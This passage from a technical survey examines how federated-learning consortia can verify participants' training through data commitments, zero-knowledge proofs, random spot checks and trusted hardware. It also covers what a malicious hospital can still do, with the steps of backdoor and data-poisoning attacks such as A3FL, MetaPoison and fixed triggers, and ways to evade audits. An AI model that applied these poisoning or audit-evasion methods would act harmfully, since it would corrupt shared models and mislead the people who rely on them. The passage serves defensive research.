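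Proofs of a model's answers have advanced further than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list a prover from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. A 2024 system for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 0.39 seconds per token, roughly 20 times as long. Some of these gains may carry over to training, but a proof of training must also cover the gradients and the update in each step, and a run has thousands of steps that depend on one another.

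### Proving less, or proving later

Researchers are also trying to avoid proving every training operation. Melissaris and colleagues check the finished decision trees against the data instead of repeating the search that produced them. For random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, this made their proofs three to six times faster than an earlier system's. The method in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. Neither method suits Hospital B's image network well. The network's local update has no tree structure to check, and B trains only briefly before sending the update to the university, so it is not close to an optimum.

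*ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lets training continue while the proofs are in progress. The system is for organisations that hold different information about the same people, such as a bank and an insurer. Each organisation commits to its data first, then proves the layers of its network in parallel, which reduced proving time by up to 73% compared with earlier methods. The system does not cover data forged before the commitment. Because training does not wait for the proofs, if one fails, the participants have to discard every later round that built on the rejected update.

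*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training data out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model performs on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of how long it had been trained. This takes far less computation, but a model trained on entirely different data could achieve the same score, so the method cannot replace a link to the dataset commitment.

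Another option is to keep the full link but prove only part of the training run. In the federated version of the protocol by Akgül and colleagues, data providers prove a small share of their training steps, and the model provider verifies a random selection of these proofs.

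## Can random spot checks replace full verification?

Random spot checks work well against a hospital that falsifies a large share of its training steps, and a few dozen checks can be enough even for a run with millions of steps. They work poorly if the hospital needs to falsify only one step. Hospital B can train at normal speed, and the auditor repeats only a small part of the work.

### Commit first, then draw the challenges

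Suppose Hospital B has published the root hash of its 10,000 scans and trains on them in batches of ten, so that one pass takes 1,000 steps. A spot check then works as follows:

1. B trains as usual and saves the model before the first step and after every step.
2. B builds a second hash tree over the saved models and publishes its root.
3. The auditor draws 60 steps at random.
4. For each of these steps, B opens the ten scans and the models before and after the step, with inclusion proofs.
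5. The auditor repeats the step and compares the result with the model B saved.

Each saved model is the result of one step and the starting point of the next, so B cannot change the model between steps. The auditor also checks that the first saved model is the one the university sent and that the last one matches B's local update. So if B manipulates the result, at least one step must be wrong.

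B must publish the second root before it learns which 60 steps will be checked. Otherwise, it could compute those steps correctly and invent the rest.

B also must not be able to influence the draw. In the Fiat–Shamir method from the previous section, the prover derives its own challenge by hashing its commitments. This is safe for a proof because a false proof has a negligible chance of passing, but if B falsifies 5% of its steps, 60 spot checks miss all of them about 4.6% of the time. B could change one salt, compute a new root and see which steps would be checked, repeating this until the checks missed every false step. That would take 22 attempts on average, each requiring only about a dozen hash computations.

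*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by hashing the commitments with a random value that becomes public only after the commitments are made, such as the hash of a later block in a blockchain. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gives every training run a single-use number and counts an aborted run as a failure, so a trainer can't keep restarting until the checks miss any cheating.

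Liu and Sharma add that, with 1% of steps checked, a cheater would need an average of about 100 full training runs to get one that passes. This seems to be a mistake, because a 1% check misses a single false step 99% of the time, so the first attempt would usually succeed. The cheater would need 100 attempts only if they falsified about 458 steps per run. The single-use number is what protects against retries.

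### How many checks are enough

Let f be the share of steps that B falsified. One random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The auditor therefore catches B with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of false steps | Chance that 60 checks catch B | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
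| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 60 checks are as effective for a million steps as for a thousand if the same fraction of steps is false. It also assumes that the auditor may draw the same step twice. Avoiding repeats helps a lot in short runs but only a little in long ones. If a 1,000-step run has one false step, the auditor needs to check 950 different steps for a 95% chance of finding it.

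Random spot checks work well against free-riders because a free-rider has to skip many steps to save much computation. If B skips 5% of the steps, it saves only 5% of the computation, and 60 checks will probably find at least one skipped step.

Scattered changes to the data are also fairly easy to catch, because one wrong scan makes its whole batch fail the check. Dahme's relabelling attack affected 0.5% of the recordings. If B relabelled that share of its scans at random after committing, almost 5% of its batches would contain at least one relabelled scan, and replaying 60 steps would catch B about 95% of the time. A single altered scan affects only one step in 1,000, so the same check would miss it 94% of the time. An auditor who checked 60 single scans instead of whole batches would miss it 99.4% of the time.

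A saboteur can do much more with one step. B could train a manipulated model elsewhere, run and record 999 honest steps, and replace the honest model with the manipulated one in the remaining step. Sixty checks would miss that step 94% of the time. A limit on how much the model may change in one step would force B to spread the manipulation over many steps, but someone would have to enforce that limit on every step, not just the sampled ones.

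The auditor is more likely to catch B if B cheats repeatedly. If B inserts one false step in each of 20 rounds and the auditor makes 60 checks per round, the chance of catching B at least once rises to 71%.

### Selective testing inside trusted hardware

An auditor who replays a step normally has to see the scans. In 2021, Zhang and Muhr avoided this by having the trusted monitor on each data provider's machine do the checking. Their scheme is an early version of commit-then-challenge for federated learning.

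The scheme treats training as a sequence of stages, each of which applies the same small calculation to many inputs. After each stage, the data provider publishes the root of a hash tree over the results. The monitor then picks a few calculations, asks for their inputs and outputs with inclusion proofs, and repeats the calculations. The data provider may be able to watch the monitor through a side channel, but by then it can no longer change its results.

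Zhang and Muhr need only two tests per stage because they combine them with a deposit. Let c be the cost of computing the most expensive stage honestly. With two tests, a deposit of c/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58c, is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If B fakes 20% of that stage, it saves 0.2c. The two tests have a 36% chance of catching B, so it loses 0.57c of its deposit on average. The system also expels B if it is caught.

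This reasoning assumes, as Zhang and Muhr state, that participants cheat only to save computation. A saboteur who values a corrupted model more than the deposit would accept the risk.

In Zhang and Muhr's largest test of a convolutional layer, a common part of image networks, the spot checks took about 1 millisecond of protected computing time for the forward and backward calculations combined. But the hash trees increased the unprotected computing time from 187 to 258 milliseconds. Running the entire layer inside the protected area took 300 milliseconds, so spot checks reduced the total time by only 14%. They argue that B can speed up the unprotected part with parallel computing.

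The 2021 experiments used Intel's SGX on a desktop processor with little protected memory. VerifiableFL has since run all of its training on protected hardware with little loss of speed, so selective testing now has less of an advantage over full protection than it did then.

### Replaying a step without seeing the scans

OPFL, published in September 2026, replaces the trusted monitor with a committee that replays training steps using secure multiparty computation. The members learn only whether the data provider passed the check.

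Before training, Hospital B pays a deposit and arranges its data in the order it will be used. It hashes each round's data together with a salt to make one leaf, then publishes the root. The root fixes both the dataset and the round in which B uses each part.

In each round, B computes a gradient from the shared model and the scheduled data. It publishes a salted hash of this gradient and sends the gradient to the committee in shares. The committee checks every gradient against its hash. The random draw that determines which data providers face an audit happens only after these checks.

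If the draw selects B, B also sends the scans and their salt in shares. The committee checks them against the root, recomputes the gradient and compares it with B's. If B fails, its update stays out of the shared model and B loses its deposit. The system accepts unselected updates without recomputing their gradients, which is why *OPFL* calls this method optimistic verification.

The hospitals need to choose the committee carefully, because members who pool enough shares can reconstruct the scans. OPFL assumes that the members follow the protocol and that too few of them collude to reconstruct the scans. It also assumes one training step per round, whereas Hospital B takes 1,000. According to the paper, the method extends to longer local training if B commits to the state after each step.

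### Telling rounding errors from cheating

Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, rounding removes each 0.4 and the result is 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in different orders, and secure computation also represents numbers differently.

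The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, but a cheat can hide changes within that tolerance. Limiting only the overall distance between two gradients is risky because it can allow a large change in a single entry. Suppose an honest replay differs by 0.001 in each of 10,000 entries. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is then 0.1, so the limit must be at least that large. A cheat who matched all the other entries exactly could shift one entry by 0.1, a hundred times the honest difference, and stay within the limit.

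OPFL instead checks how the differences are distributed. Before training, the verifier runs 100 honest steps both on a graphics processor and in secure computation. For each step, it records 21 percentiles of the absolute and relative differences, from the 2nd to the 98th, along with the largest single difference. The limit for each measure is its highest value across these steps, multiplied by a safety factor such as 3 or 4. An audited gradient's differences must stay below every limit.

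Calibration needs enough steps to cover normal variation. With 20 steps, the limits for the language model BERT rejected 32.4% of honest steps when the texts were longer than those used for calibration. With 100 steps, they rejected none in any of the four settings tested.

### OPFL's results

The experiments used the small image network LeNet and two language models, BERT and Qwen3, with up to 600 million parameters. For the language models, only LoRA matrices in the last two layers were trainable. The attackers reused old gradients, reversed them, amplified them or trained on wrong labels. OPFL rejected all of these attacks and did not reject any honest steps.

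A stronger attacker knew the limits and searched for a change within them that would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. This attack never succeeded against OPFL. On LeNet, the same kind of attack succeeded in 89.5% to 99.5% of cases against four rules that only restrict an update's size or direction, without replaying anything.

These tests assumed an audit of every attacked step. In practice, the audit rate determines how often a bad update goes undetected. The table gives *OPFL*'s estimates for five data providers training a small LeNet for 1,000 rounds, and the chance of catching a provider who skips 100 of those rounds. The deposit is in multiples of the computing cost the provider saves.

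| Audit rate | Verification time | Chance of catching 100 skipped rounds | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 seconds | 63% | 1.76 |
| 5% | 96 seconds | 99.4% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 192 seconds | over 99.99% | 1.11 |
| 100% | 1,920 seconds | 100% | none |

The deposits allow for a 1% risk that an honest provider fails by accident. At an audit rate of 1%, a provider who skips only one round also has a 1% risk of being caught, so by the paper's formula, no deposit would deter a provider from skipping one round.

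*OPFL* reports that auditing 1% of the steps is 98.6 times faster than replaying everything in secure computation and 625.5 times faster than the zero-knowledge system ZKSL. Most of the first speedup comes from checking only one step in a hundred. If the providers also proved only 1% of their steps with ZKSL, OPFL would be only about six times faster. The ZKSL times are extrapolated from another paper's measurements on different hardware.

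The estimates also leave out communication and the overhead of commitments. This could matter because the committee has to check the hash of every gradient in secure computation, not just those of the audited 1%. Arc reports that hashing is slow in secure computation, so the real saving is probably smaller.

### Longer intervals between saved models

A model with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes, so saving it after each of Hospital B's 1,000 steps would fill 400 gigabytes. OVIG therefore saves the model only once every s steps and replays the whole interval between two saved models.

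Su and colleagues designed OVIG for a company that pays a cloud provider to train its model, not for federated learning. The auditors receive the training data, and the system offers no privacy during audits. Hospital B could use OVIG only if the auditors had permission to see its scans. OVIG also assumes that most committee members are honest and that participants act in their own financial interest.

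Like OPFL, OVIG compares the distribution of gradient differences with limits from honest runs. Su and colleagues calibrated these limits on ten types of graphics processor. They compared OVIG with an older method, proof-of-learning, in a version that compares saved weights by a single distance. When a model was saved every 2,000 steps, an adaptive attacker defeated proof-of-learning in 11% of cases on BERT and in all cases on Qwen3 and an image network, while OVIG stopped every attack.

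They also showed that testing the finished model can't replace verification. An attacker changed ten chosen predictions of the image network while lowering its overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

In a training run of one million steps for a model with 24.9 million trainable weights, saving the model every 2,000 steps instead of after every step reduced storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes (both in binary units). With 5% of the intervals audited, verification added 14.3% to the computing time.

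But longer intervals mean fewer independent checks. The million steps form 500 intervals, and the committee replays 25 of them. A provider could put 100 false steps into a single interval and go undetected 95% of the time. If the committee checked 5% of the individual steps instead, the same 100 false steps would go undetected only 0.6% of the time. OVIG relies on deposits to make up for this, and the required deposit rises from $493 at an audit rate of 5% to $2,436 at 1%.

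False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. Limits that Su and colleagues calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another dataset. If such errors were independent, an honest provider would fail at least one of 25 checks about 24% of the time. Su and colleagues assume 0.5% in their payment model. A federation whose hospitals have different scanners and patients should therefore test the limits on each hospital's data before using them to impose penalties.

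### Replaying on the trainer's own machine

Training Witnesses runs the replay on the machine that does the training. Liu and Sharma developed it so that researchers could show which data went into a language model. A checking program records a short fingerprint of the model before and after every update, along with a hash of the data. It then replays the update with a probability of about 1%. The replay uses the same compiled program on the same kind of processor, so the checker can require an exact match and doesn't need to allow for rounding errors.

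On models with one to two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A checker who checks 1% of updates at random has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 299 updates. The same calculation gives a 95% chance of catching the trainer with 299 checks when 1% of steps are false.

The design would suit a hospital because the scans never leave its computers. However, Hospital B would control the machine that runs the checker. Liu and Sharma hide the checker's secret keys in a deliberately scrambled program and assume that B can neither extract its code nor imitate it. This assumption is a weak basis for trust because B can study the program for as long as it likes. Their security proof covers a different version, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the checker ran correctly, but they measured the speed of the scrambled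 program. The version with proven security would probably be much slower.

### Audits after the model is in use

Sometimes a consortium has no reason for suspicion until the finished model makes strange mistakes. *Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021), a platform for joint training in secure multiparty computation, provides an audit for this case. Each party signs and publishes a commitment to its data. Before training, the joint computation checks that all inputs match their commitments. If problems appear later, the parties enter their data again, and the audit compares it with the commitments. The audit can then search the data, for example for training records that resemble the cases the model got wrong.

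A guilty party could sabotage the audit by entering data that makes the computation fail, and in many protocols nobody can tell who caused the failure. Cerebro therefore brings in an outside auditor, who runs a separate secure computation with each party without seeing its data. Cerebro assumes that the auditor does not collude or abort, so any failure must be the party's fault. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the auditor can examine only one dataset at a time, so it could not check, for example, whether two hospitals had entered the same patients. Their system, Arc, can audit several datasets together because it requires a protocol that identifies whoever aborts.

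Checking the commitments takes far longer than making them. For 27,000 records with 23 values each, a party needed 24.4 seconds to create and sign its commitment. Checking it took about 4.5 days with a method that handles the records separately and 2.23 hours with one that combines them.

The faster method is itself a random challenge. Like Arc's check, it evaluates the data as a polynomial at a random point s. The parties draw s only after entering their data. With s = 10, the values 5 and 2 give 5 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 250. The values 15 and 1 also give 250, so a party that knew s in advance could enter those instead.

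Such an audit would establish less in federated learning. Cerebro's joint computation trains on the data it has just checked. A match a year later, however, would not show that Hospital B had trained on the scans it registered.

The audit also fails if the data no longer exists. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) points out that a party can falsely claim to have lost its data. The other parties cannot disprove this or recover the data from the commitment. Cerebro addresses this by identifying any party that is offline or aborts during an audit as malicious. This removes the incentive to lie, but it also punishes an honest hospital whose disk has failed.

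Liao and colleagues also criticise the faster method because it reports tampering when a party has only changed the order of its records. A root hash has the same limitation, but a hospital can avoid the problem by storing the original order with the data.

Spot checks during training need a similar rule about missing data. Otherwise, B could claim that a disk error destroyed exactly the saved model the auditor asked for. A consortium could require each hospital to keep its scans and saved models for a fixed period and to store an encrypted backup at another institution, with the key split among several members. A hospital with a broken disk could then still pass the audit by opening its backup, so it would have no excuse for refusing to do so.

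## What can a malicious or adaptive participant still do?

Once the consortium verifies training, Hospital B risks detection if it changes its data between rounds. It can still commit to bad data at the start, and other attacks become possible if the consortium is careless about when and where B publishes its root.

### The exact guarantee

The guarantee has three conditions:

1. B publishes its root c before the first round.
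2. Everyone who checks B's work uses the same c.
3. In every round t, B supplies valid evidence that its update came from the agreed training procedure, applied to the current shared model and to a dataset Dₜ with root c.

Over T rounds, it then follows that

D₁ = D₂ = … = D_T

unless B has found a hash collision or forged the evidence. Two different datasets with the same root would amount to a collision, so B has to use the same data every time or fail to produce valid evidence in some round.

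The others notice the change immediately if a proof is missing. An audit of an attested record also reveals it, while spot checks detect it only with some probability.

The guarantee covers only the data that enters training, so B can still do anything with other copies on its disks. B can also stop participating.

### Nine attacks

A commitment only prevents B from later presenting a clean dataset as the one it registered. By itself, it stops none of the attacks in this table.

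| Attack | Does a commitment with verified training stop it? | What else the consortium needs |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping data between rounds | Yes | Nothing |
| Sending a fabricated update | Yes | Nothing |
| Training on a convenient subset | Yes, if the procedure covers every record | A rule on which patients B must register |
| Choosing the batch order | Only if B cannot influence the random seed | A random value drawn after the commitment |
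| Committing late | No | A deadline before B sees any shared model |
| Showing different roots to different parties | No | One log that everyone reads |
| Reusing another provider's data | No | A comparison across datasets |
| Entering under several identities | No | Control over who may join |
| Committing poisoned data from the start | No | Quality checks and limits on updates |

*Dynamic backdoor attacks against federated learning* (Huang, 2020) describes an early example of swapping training data. The attacker writes "KDD" on pictures of fish and labels them as dogs. Once the shared model has learned this, the attacker switches to pictures of dogs with "ACM" written on them, labelled as spiders. If the root is fixed and the consortium verifies training, the second set does not match the root. The attacker could commit to both sets before training, but would then have to choose both targets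 in advance and train on both in every round.

Verified training also rules out fabricated updates, since B has to show that its update came from the agreed computation. It only partly prevents B from using a convenient subset of its data. If the agreed procedure uses all 10,000 registered scans, B cannot skip 8,000 of them, but it can register only the patients that suit it. Every later check then succeeds because the root commits B to the biased selection.

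The order of the batches matters because later records have more influence on the result. In the toy model, B starts with one weight, w = 2, and uses a step size of 0.5 on two records with x = 1, one with y = 0 and the other with y = 4. If B trains on the y = 0 record first, w goes from 2 to 1 and then to 2.5. In the opposite order, the same committed data takes w from 2 to 3 and then to 1.5.

B must therefore be unable to influence the random seed that determines the order. Deriving the seed from the shared model removes most of B's influence, but if B submits its update last, it could calculate the next shared model for several permitted variants of that update, for example with different noise, and submit the one that leads to the order it prefers. A public random value drawn after all updates have arrived prevents this.

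### Late commitments and different roots

If B is allowed to publish its root after seeing some of the shared models, it can fit its data to them. It can do this only once, but once may be enough near the end of training, when the model changes little from round to round. A hospital that joins halfway through should therefore publish its root before it receives any model.

The consortium also needs proof of the date, which an append-only log run by someone else can provide.

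B can also commit on time but give different roots to different people. Suppose B has a clean dataset with root b3 and a poisoned one with root c9. B registers c9 with the university, which checks B's training evidence against that root. A regulator who later checks the data's quality receives b3 and sees only clean scans. Both checks succeed, although they concern different datasets.

Rizzini and colleagues discuss the same trick for a dishonest server that shows different models to different participants. Participants can counter it by accepting only models that match a shared log, and the consortium can handle dataset roots the same way. B should also sign its entry, because otherwise a university that passes the roots on could substitute a false one and make B look guilty. Four hospitals could even read their roots aloud at a meeting and record them in the minutes.

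### Copied data and extra identities

Hospital B could download a public collection of scans and register it as its own, or use a copy of Hospital A's data. Comparing the root hashes would not reveal this, because different salts produce different roots for identical scans. Someone would have to compare the datasets, for example in a joint secure computation like the audits in Arc.

If B published A's root without having A's data, it would pass as a registered participant only until the first round. It would then have no scans that match the root, so it could not produce evidence of training.

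Extra identities are more dangerous because they increase hospital B's influence. In an unweighted average of four hospitals, B has a 25% share. If it also enters under a second name, it controls two of five shares, or 40%. With three names, it controls half. Each identity can have its own root and valid training evidence.

Commitments cannot prevent this. Rizzini and colleagues suggest requiring deposits, setting quotas, attesting identities or letting the participating organisations control admission. A hospital consortium can easily control admission, though it still has to watch for two members under common control.

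### Poisoned data from the start

An attacker can prepare bad data before committing to it, then follow every rule. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested how much damage malicious participants can do when they alter their training data but otherwise follow the protocol. The study did not use commitments, but these participants would have passed every check against a root published before training.

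The task was to recognise sketches from ten classes, such as circles, stars and donuts. Ten participants started from an accurate model and trained only its last layer for 50 rounds. The attackers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Each attacker added a white 32-pixel trigger to 20% of its sketches and relabelled them as donuts. The success rate is the share of other test sketches that the final model classified as donuts when the trigger was added.

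| Malicious participants out of 10 | Share of all training sketches with the trigger | Backdoor success | Accuracy on normal sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

The accuracy on normal sketches hardly changed, so an ordinary test of the model would not have revealed the backdoor.

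A second attack relabelled circles as donuts without changing the images. With three malicious participants, the final model mistook 12.6% of circles for donuts. With five, it mistook 0.6%, the same as without an attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the attackers at random for each run, and the three did more damage because they happened to hold 64% of all circles, while the five held only 21%. In a hospital consortium, one specialised hospital with most of the cases of a rare tumour could therefore do more harm than several others together.

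The backdoor figures probably understate the risk for models trained in full. Because most of the network was frozen, it could not learn new features to recognise the trigger. The success rate was also still rising when training ended. With five attackers, it rose from 27.3% to 31.3% in the last ten rounds. However, each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

### How much an attacker loses when it cannot adapt

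A fixed root forces the attacker to choose its poison in advance. To see what this costs, it helps to look at an attack that relies on adapting. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, let the attacker redesign the trigger during training. Whenever the server selects a malicious participant, it does the following:

1. It takes the current shared model W and makes a copy, W′.
2. It trains the copy to ignore the trigger and give the correct labels.
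3. It adjusts the trigger's pixels so that the trigger fools both W and W′.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, then puts the new trigger on 25% of its training images, trains on them and sends the update.

In the third step, the attacker minimises

L(x with trigger, target label; W) + λ · L(x with trigger, target label; W′)

where L is the model's error and λ determines how much the copy counts. The copy represents a future in which the other participants' training has started to erase the backdoor.

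Zhang and colleagues tested the A3FL backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, with 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attack took place in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds. With one malicious participant and a limit on the size of updates, A3FL succeeded in 99.75% of cases, while four other attacks reached at most 13.9%. With five malicious participants, the backdoor still worked in more than 80% of cases 1,000 rounds after the attack ended.

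This gap does not measure the value of adapting, because two of the four other attacks also optimise their triggers. A direct test would compare A3FL with a version whose trigger and poisoned images stay the same from the first round. Under the same limit on updates, changing λ over a wide range that included zero changed the success rate by only 0.5 percentage points, so looking ahead contributed little in that setting. The attacker's ability to fit the trigger to a current model seems to be what matters.

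*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive triggers under the same conditions. Attackers controlled 10% of the participants and could poison 20 of the 64 images in each batch. They attacked for 300 rounds, starting after the model had converged. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, a fixed trigger succeeded in 58.2% of cases, compared with 96.9% for the adaptive attack A3FL and 100% for IBA, which trains a generator to produce its triggers.

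The advantage was less consistent on FEMNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwriting images. The fixed trigger reached 65.2%, A3FL 60.1% and IBA 97.6%. Dao and colleagues explain that such images leave less room to design an effective trigger. Hospital scans are often greyscale too but much larger, so this result may not apply to them.

A3FL's original figures may also be too high. Dao and colleagues found that its published code allowed pixel values between −2 and 2, although valid values range from 0 to 1. Correcting the error made the attack much weaker.

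On these figures, an attacker using a fixed trigger loses about 40 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, it loses 32 points compared with IBA and none compared with A3FL. However, the attackers with fixed triggers didn't have to fix their datasets, so they could still choose which images to poison in each batch and wait for the model to converge. An attacker bound by a root hash would have to include its poisoned images from the first round. The experiments don't show whether this would weaken the attack or give the model more time to learn the backdoor.

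B could regain some control over timing by committing to a poisoned dataset, reporting technical problems in the early rounds and taking part only near the end. All its evidence would still be valid. A consortium can limit this by requiring each participant to join a minimum number of rounds or by choosing each round's participants at random.

The attacker can also adapt after training. In experiments by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adaptive triggers succeeded in up to 60% of cases before the attackers had poisoned anything, because such triggers exploit weaknesses the model already has. B receives the final model and can search it for these weaknesses, whatever data it committed to. Part of the advantage of adaptive attacks therefore doesn't depend on the training data, and a commitment can't remove it.

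### Simulating training before committing

B can test different poisons before it commits to a dataset. It usually knows the type of model and the training procedure, and often the starting model. It could divide its own scans among four simulated hospitals, run the whole federation on its own computers with each poison, and then commit to the most effective one.

Experiments in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) suggest that such a simulation can help an attacker even without the other participants' data. The attacker uses its own data to imitate the others' training for several rounds ahead, then calculates which update would best survive. On CIFAR-10, it looked nine steps ahead. In one experiment, the attacker sent only 100 of 20,000 updates, yet the backdoor worked in 60% of cases at the end of training, compared with 20% for an attack that did not look ahead.

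Verified training would block this attack, because the attacker designs the update directly instead of obtaining it from training data. But the experiments show that a participant's own data can be a good enough substitute for everyone else's. The substitution may work less well among hospitals with different scanners and patients.

Wen and colleagues give three reasons why poisoning data in advance is harder than manipulating updates. The attacker does not know what state the model will be in when it trains on the poison, cannot revise the attack each round, and knows the model's design and training settings only approximately. The last reason mostly does not apply in federated learning, because participants need to know the design and settings to take part. A dataset commitment with verified training keeps the attacker from revising the attack each round.

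*MetaPoison* (2020) describes a way around the first obstacle. The method was developed for ordinary training on one central dataset. It trains 24 substitute models and stops them at different stages, from nearly untrained to nearly finished. It then adjusts the poisoned images until they work on average across all 24 models. The images should therefore work at whatever point in the real training they are used.

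Making the poisoned images takes little computing power. Each image requires 5,760 passes through a model, because it is adjusted over 60 rounds, with four passes through each of 24 models per round. Producing 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor. Hospital B could easily do this before registering its data, although *MetaPoison*'s results do not show how well the images' effect would survive averaging with other hospitals' updates.

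A consortium can make the simulation less accurate by withholding the starting model and all random seeds until every hospital has published its root. This helps less if training starts from a well-known public model. An attacker can also prepare for uncertainty by using many substitute models, as *MetaPoison* does. Fixing the data stops B from using feedback from the real training run, but how much this hinders a well-prepared attacker is an open question.

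### Limits on unusual updates

If B's data is bad but does not change, the university can limit the effect of B's update by using robust aggregation. This replaces the plain average with a rule that reduces the influence of outliers.

Suppose three hospitals propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and B proposes 9. The average is about 3.0. The median, the middle of the sorted values, is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Norm clipping shrinks any update above a set size, so with a limit of 1.5 the average falls to 1.15. Another rule, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours.

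These rules are less effective against moderate changes. If B asks for 1.5 instead of 9, clipping does not change its update, and B can pull the weight a little further in every round. Dao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show the difference. The last column is for attackers who greatly enlarge their updates in a single round, and the other columns are for attackers who act repeatedly.

| Rule | Fixed trigger | A3FL | IBA | Fixed trigger, one enlarged update |
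|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stop enlarged updates almost completely but do little against repeated small ones. Against a fixed trigger, the trimmed mean does worse than the plain average. Krum works well against the fixed trigger but fails against enlarged updates, because they resemble one another and Krum treats them as the consensus.

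Krum also discards most of what the honest participants have learned. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model's accuracy without any attack was 92.3% with plain averaging, 84.6% with Krum, and 65.6% with the median. Norm clipping did not reduce accuracy. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, so four hospitals are too few.

FLTrust instead gives the server a small, clean dataset of its own. In each round, the university would train on this dataset and compare the direction of every hospital's update with that of its own. Updates that point in a similar direction get more weight, and those that point the opposite way get none. The university also rescales all updates to the length of its own update, so that nobody gains influence by sending larger numbers.

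Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the server 1,000 clean sketches to use with FLTrust. With three malicious participants out of ten, backdoor success fell from 21.9% to 1.8%, and with five it fell from 31.3% to 4.0%. Accuracy on normal sketches did not drop. When all ten were malicious, the backdoor still succeeded 50.2% of the time, because every update FLTrust received was poisoned.

The test favoured FLTrust because the server's sketches came from the same source as the test sketches and the attackers did not try to evade the rule. Dao and colleagues object more generally that a server with clean data contradicts the purpose of federated learning. That objection is weaker for a university that can use public scans or scans from patients who have consented. A more practical problem is that updates from an honest children's hospital may look wrong if the server's scans all show adults.

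Commitments and robust aggregation compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can design an update that stays just within its limits, and such attacks have defeated several rules. Verified training prevents B from designing its update directly, so B can only prepare a dataset in advance and hope that training on it will produce such an update. Robust aggregation limits the damage from poisoned data that B has properly committed.

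A commitment also helps the university investigate if B's updates become suspicious. An auditor with permission to see the scans can ask B to open the data behind those updates, and B cannot substitute a clean dataset at that point.

The combination is harder to use with secure aggregation, because the university cannot see the individual updates to compare them. Hospitals can instead prove that their hidden updates respect a size limit. Rizzini and colleagues describe ACORN, a system that does this with zero-knowledge proofs. For a small image network, a participant took 17.4 seconds to create the proof, and checking it took 72 milliseconds. Such a proof can replace norm clipping, but not a rule like Krum, which compares the updates with each other.

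The hospitals also need to know that the university applied the agreed rule. In VerifiableFL, the attested record of the averaging step shows this, whichever rule the consortium chooses. Guo and colleagues note that their records remain valid however many participants are malicious, while rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean require an honest majority. If B controls half of the identities in the federation, the records can still prove that everyone followed the procedure, but the aggregation rule may treat the poisoned updates as normal.

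Testing the finished model cannot fill this gap either. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result showing that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A consortium that wants more assurance has to examine the committed data.

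## Can committed data be checked for quality without being seen?

A root hash can be computed from bad data as well as good, so someone has to examine the data itself to check its quality. But the university and the other hospitals are not allowed to see Hospital B's scans.

Researchers have proposed four ways to give the other participants confidence in the quality of B's data without showing it to them. B can clean the data with agreed software on trusted hardware, let a trusted inspector examine it, prove statistics about it, or answer questions about it after training. All four depend on the commitment, because without it B could get a good result for one dataset and train on another.

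### Cleaning the data on trusted hardware

VerifiableFL runs data cleaning in its own exclave, like any other task. Suppose B has registered a dataset with the root b3, and the consortium wants blank and duplicate images removed. The cleaning program reads the scans under b3 and writes the ones it keeps to a new disk with the root d8. The hardware signs a record that contains b3, the measurement of the program, and d8. The auditor then checks that all of B's training records list d8 as the dataset root. If one of them lists b3, B trained on the uncleaned scans.

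The auditor needs only the hashes for this. It should also check that the cleaning started from b3, since otherwise B could clean and use a dataset it never registered.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea with a filter for toxic text. In their GPT-2 experiment, each of the four data providers ran a small classifier over its share of the Wikipedia text and removed the passages the classifier flagged. This took 257 seconds per provider, or about 2% of the GPT-2 training time.

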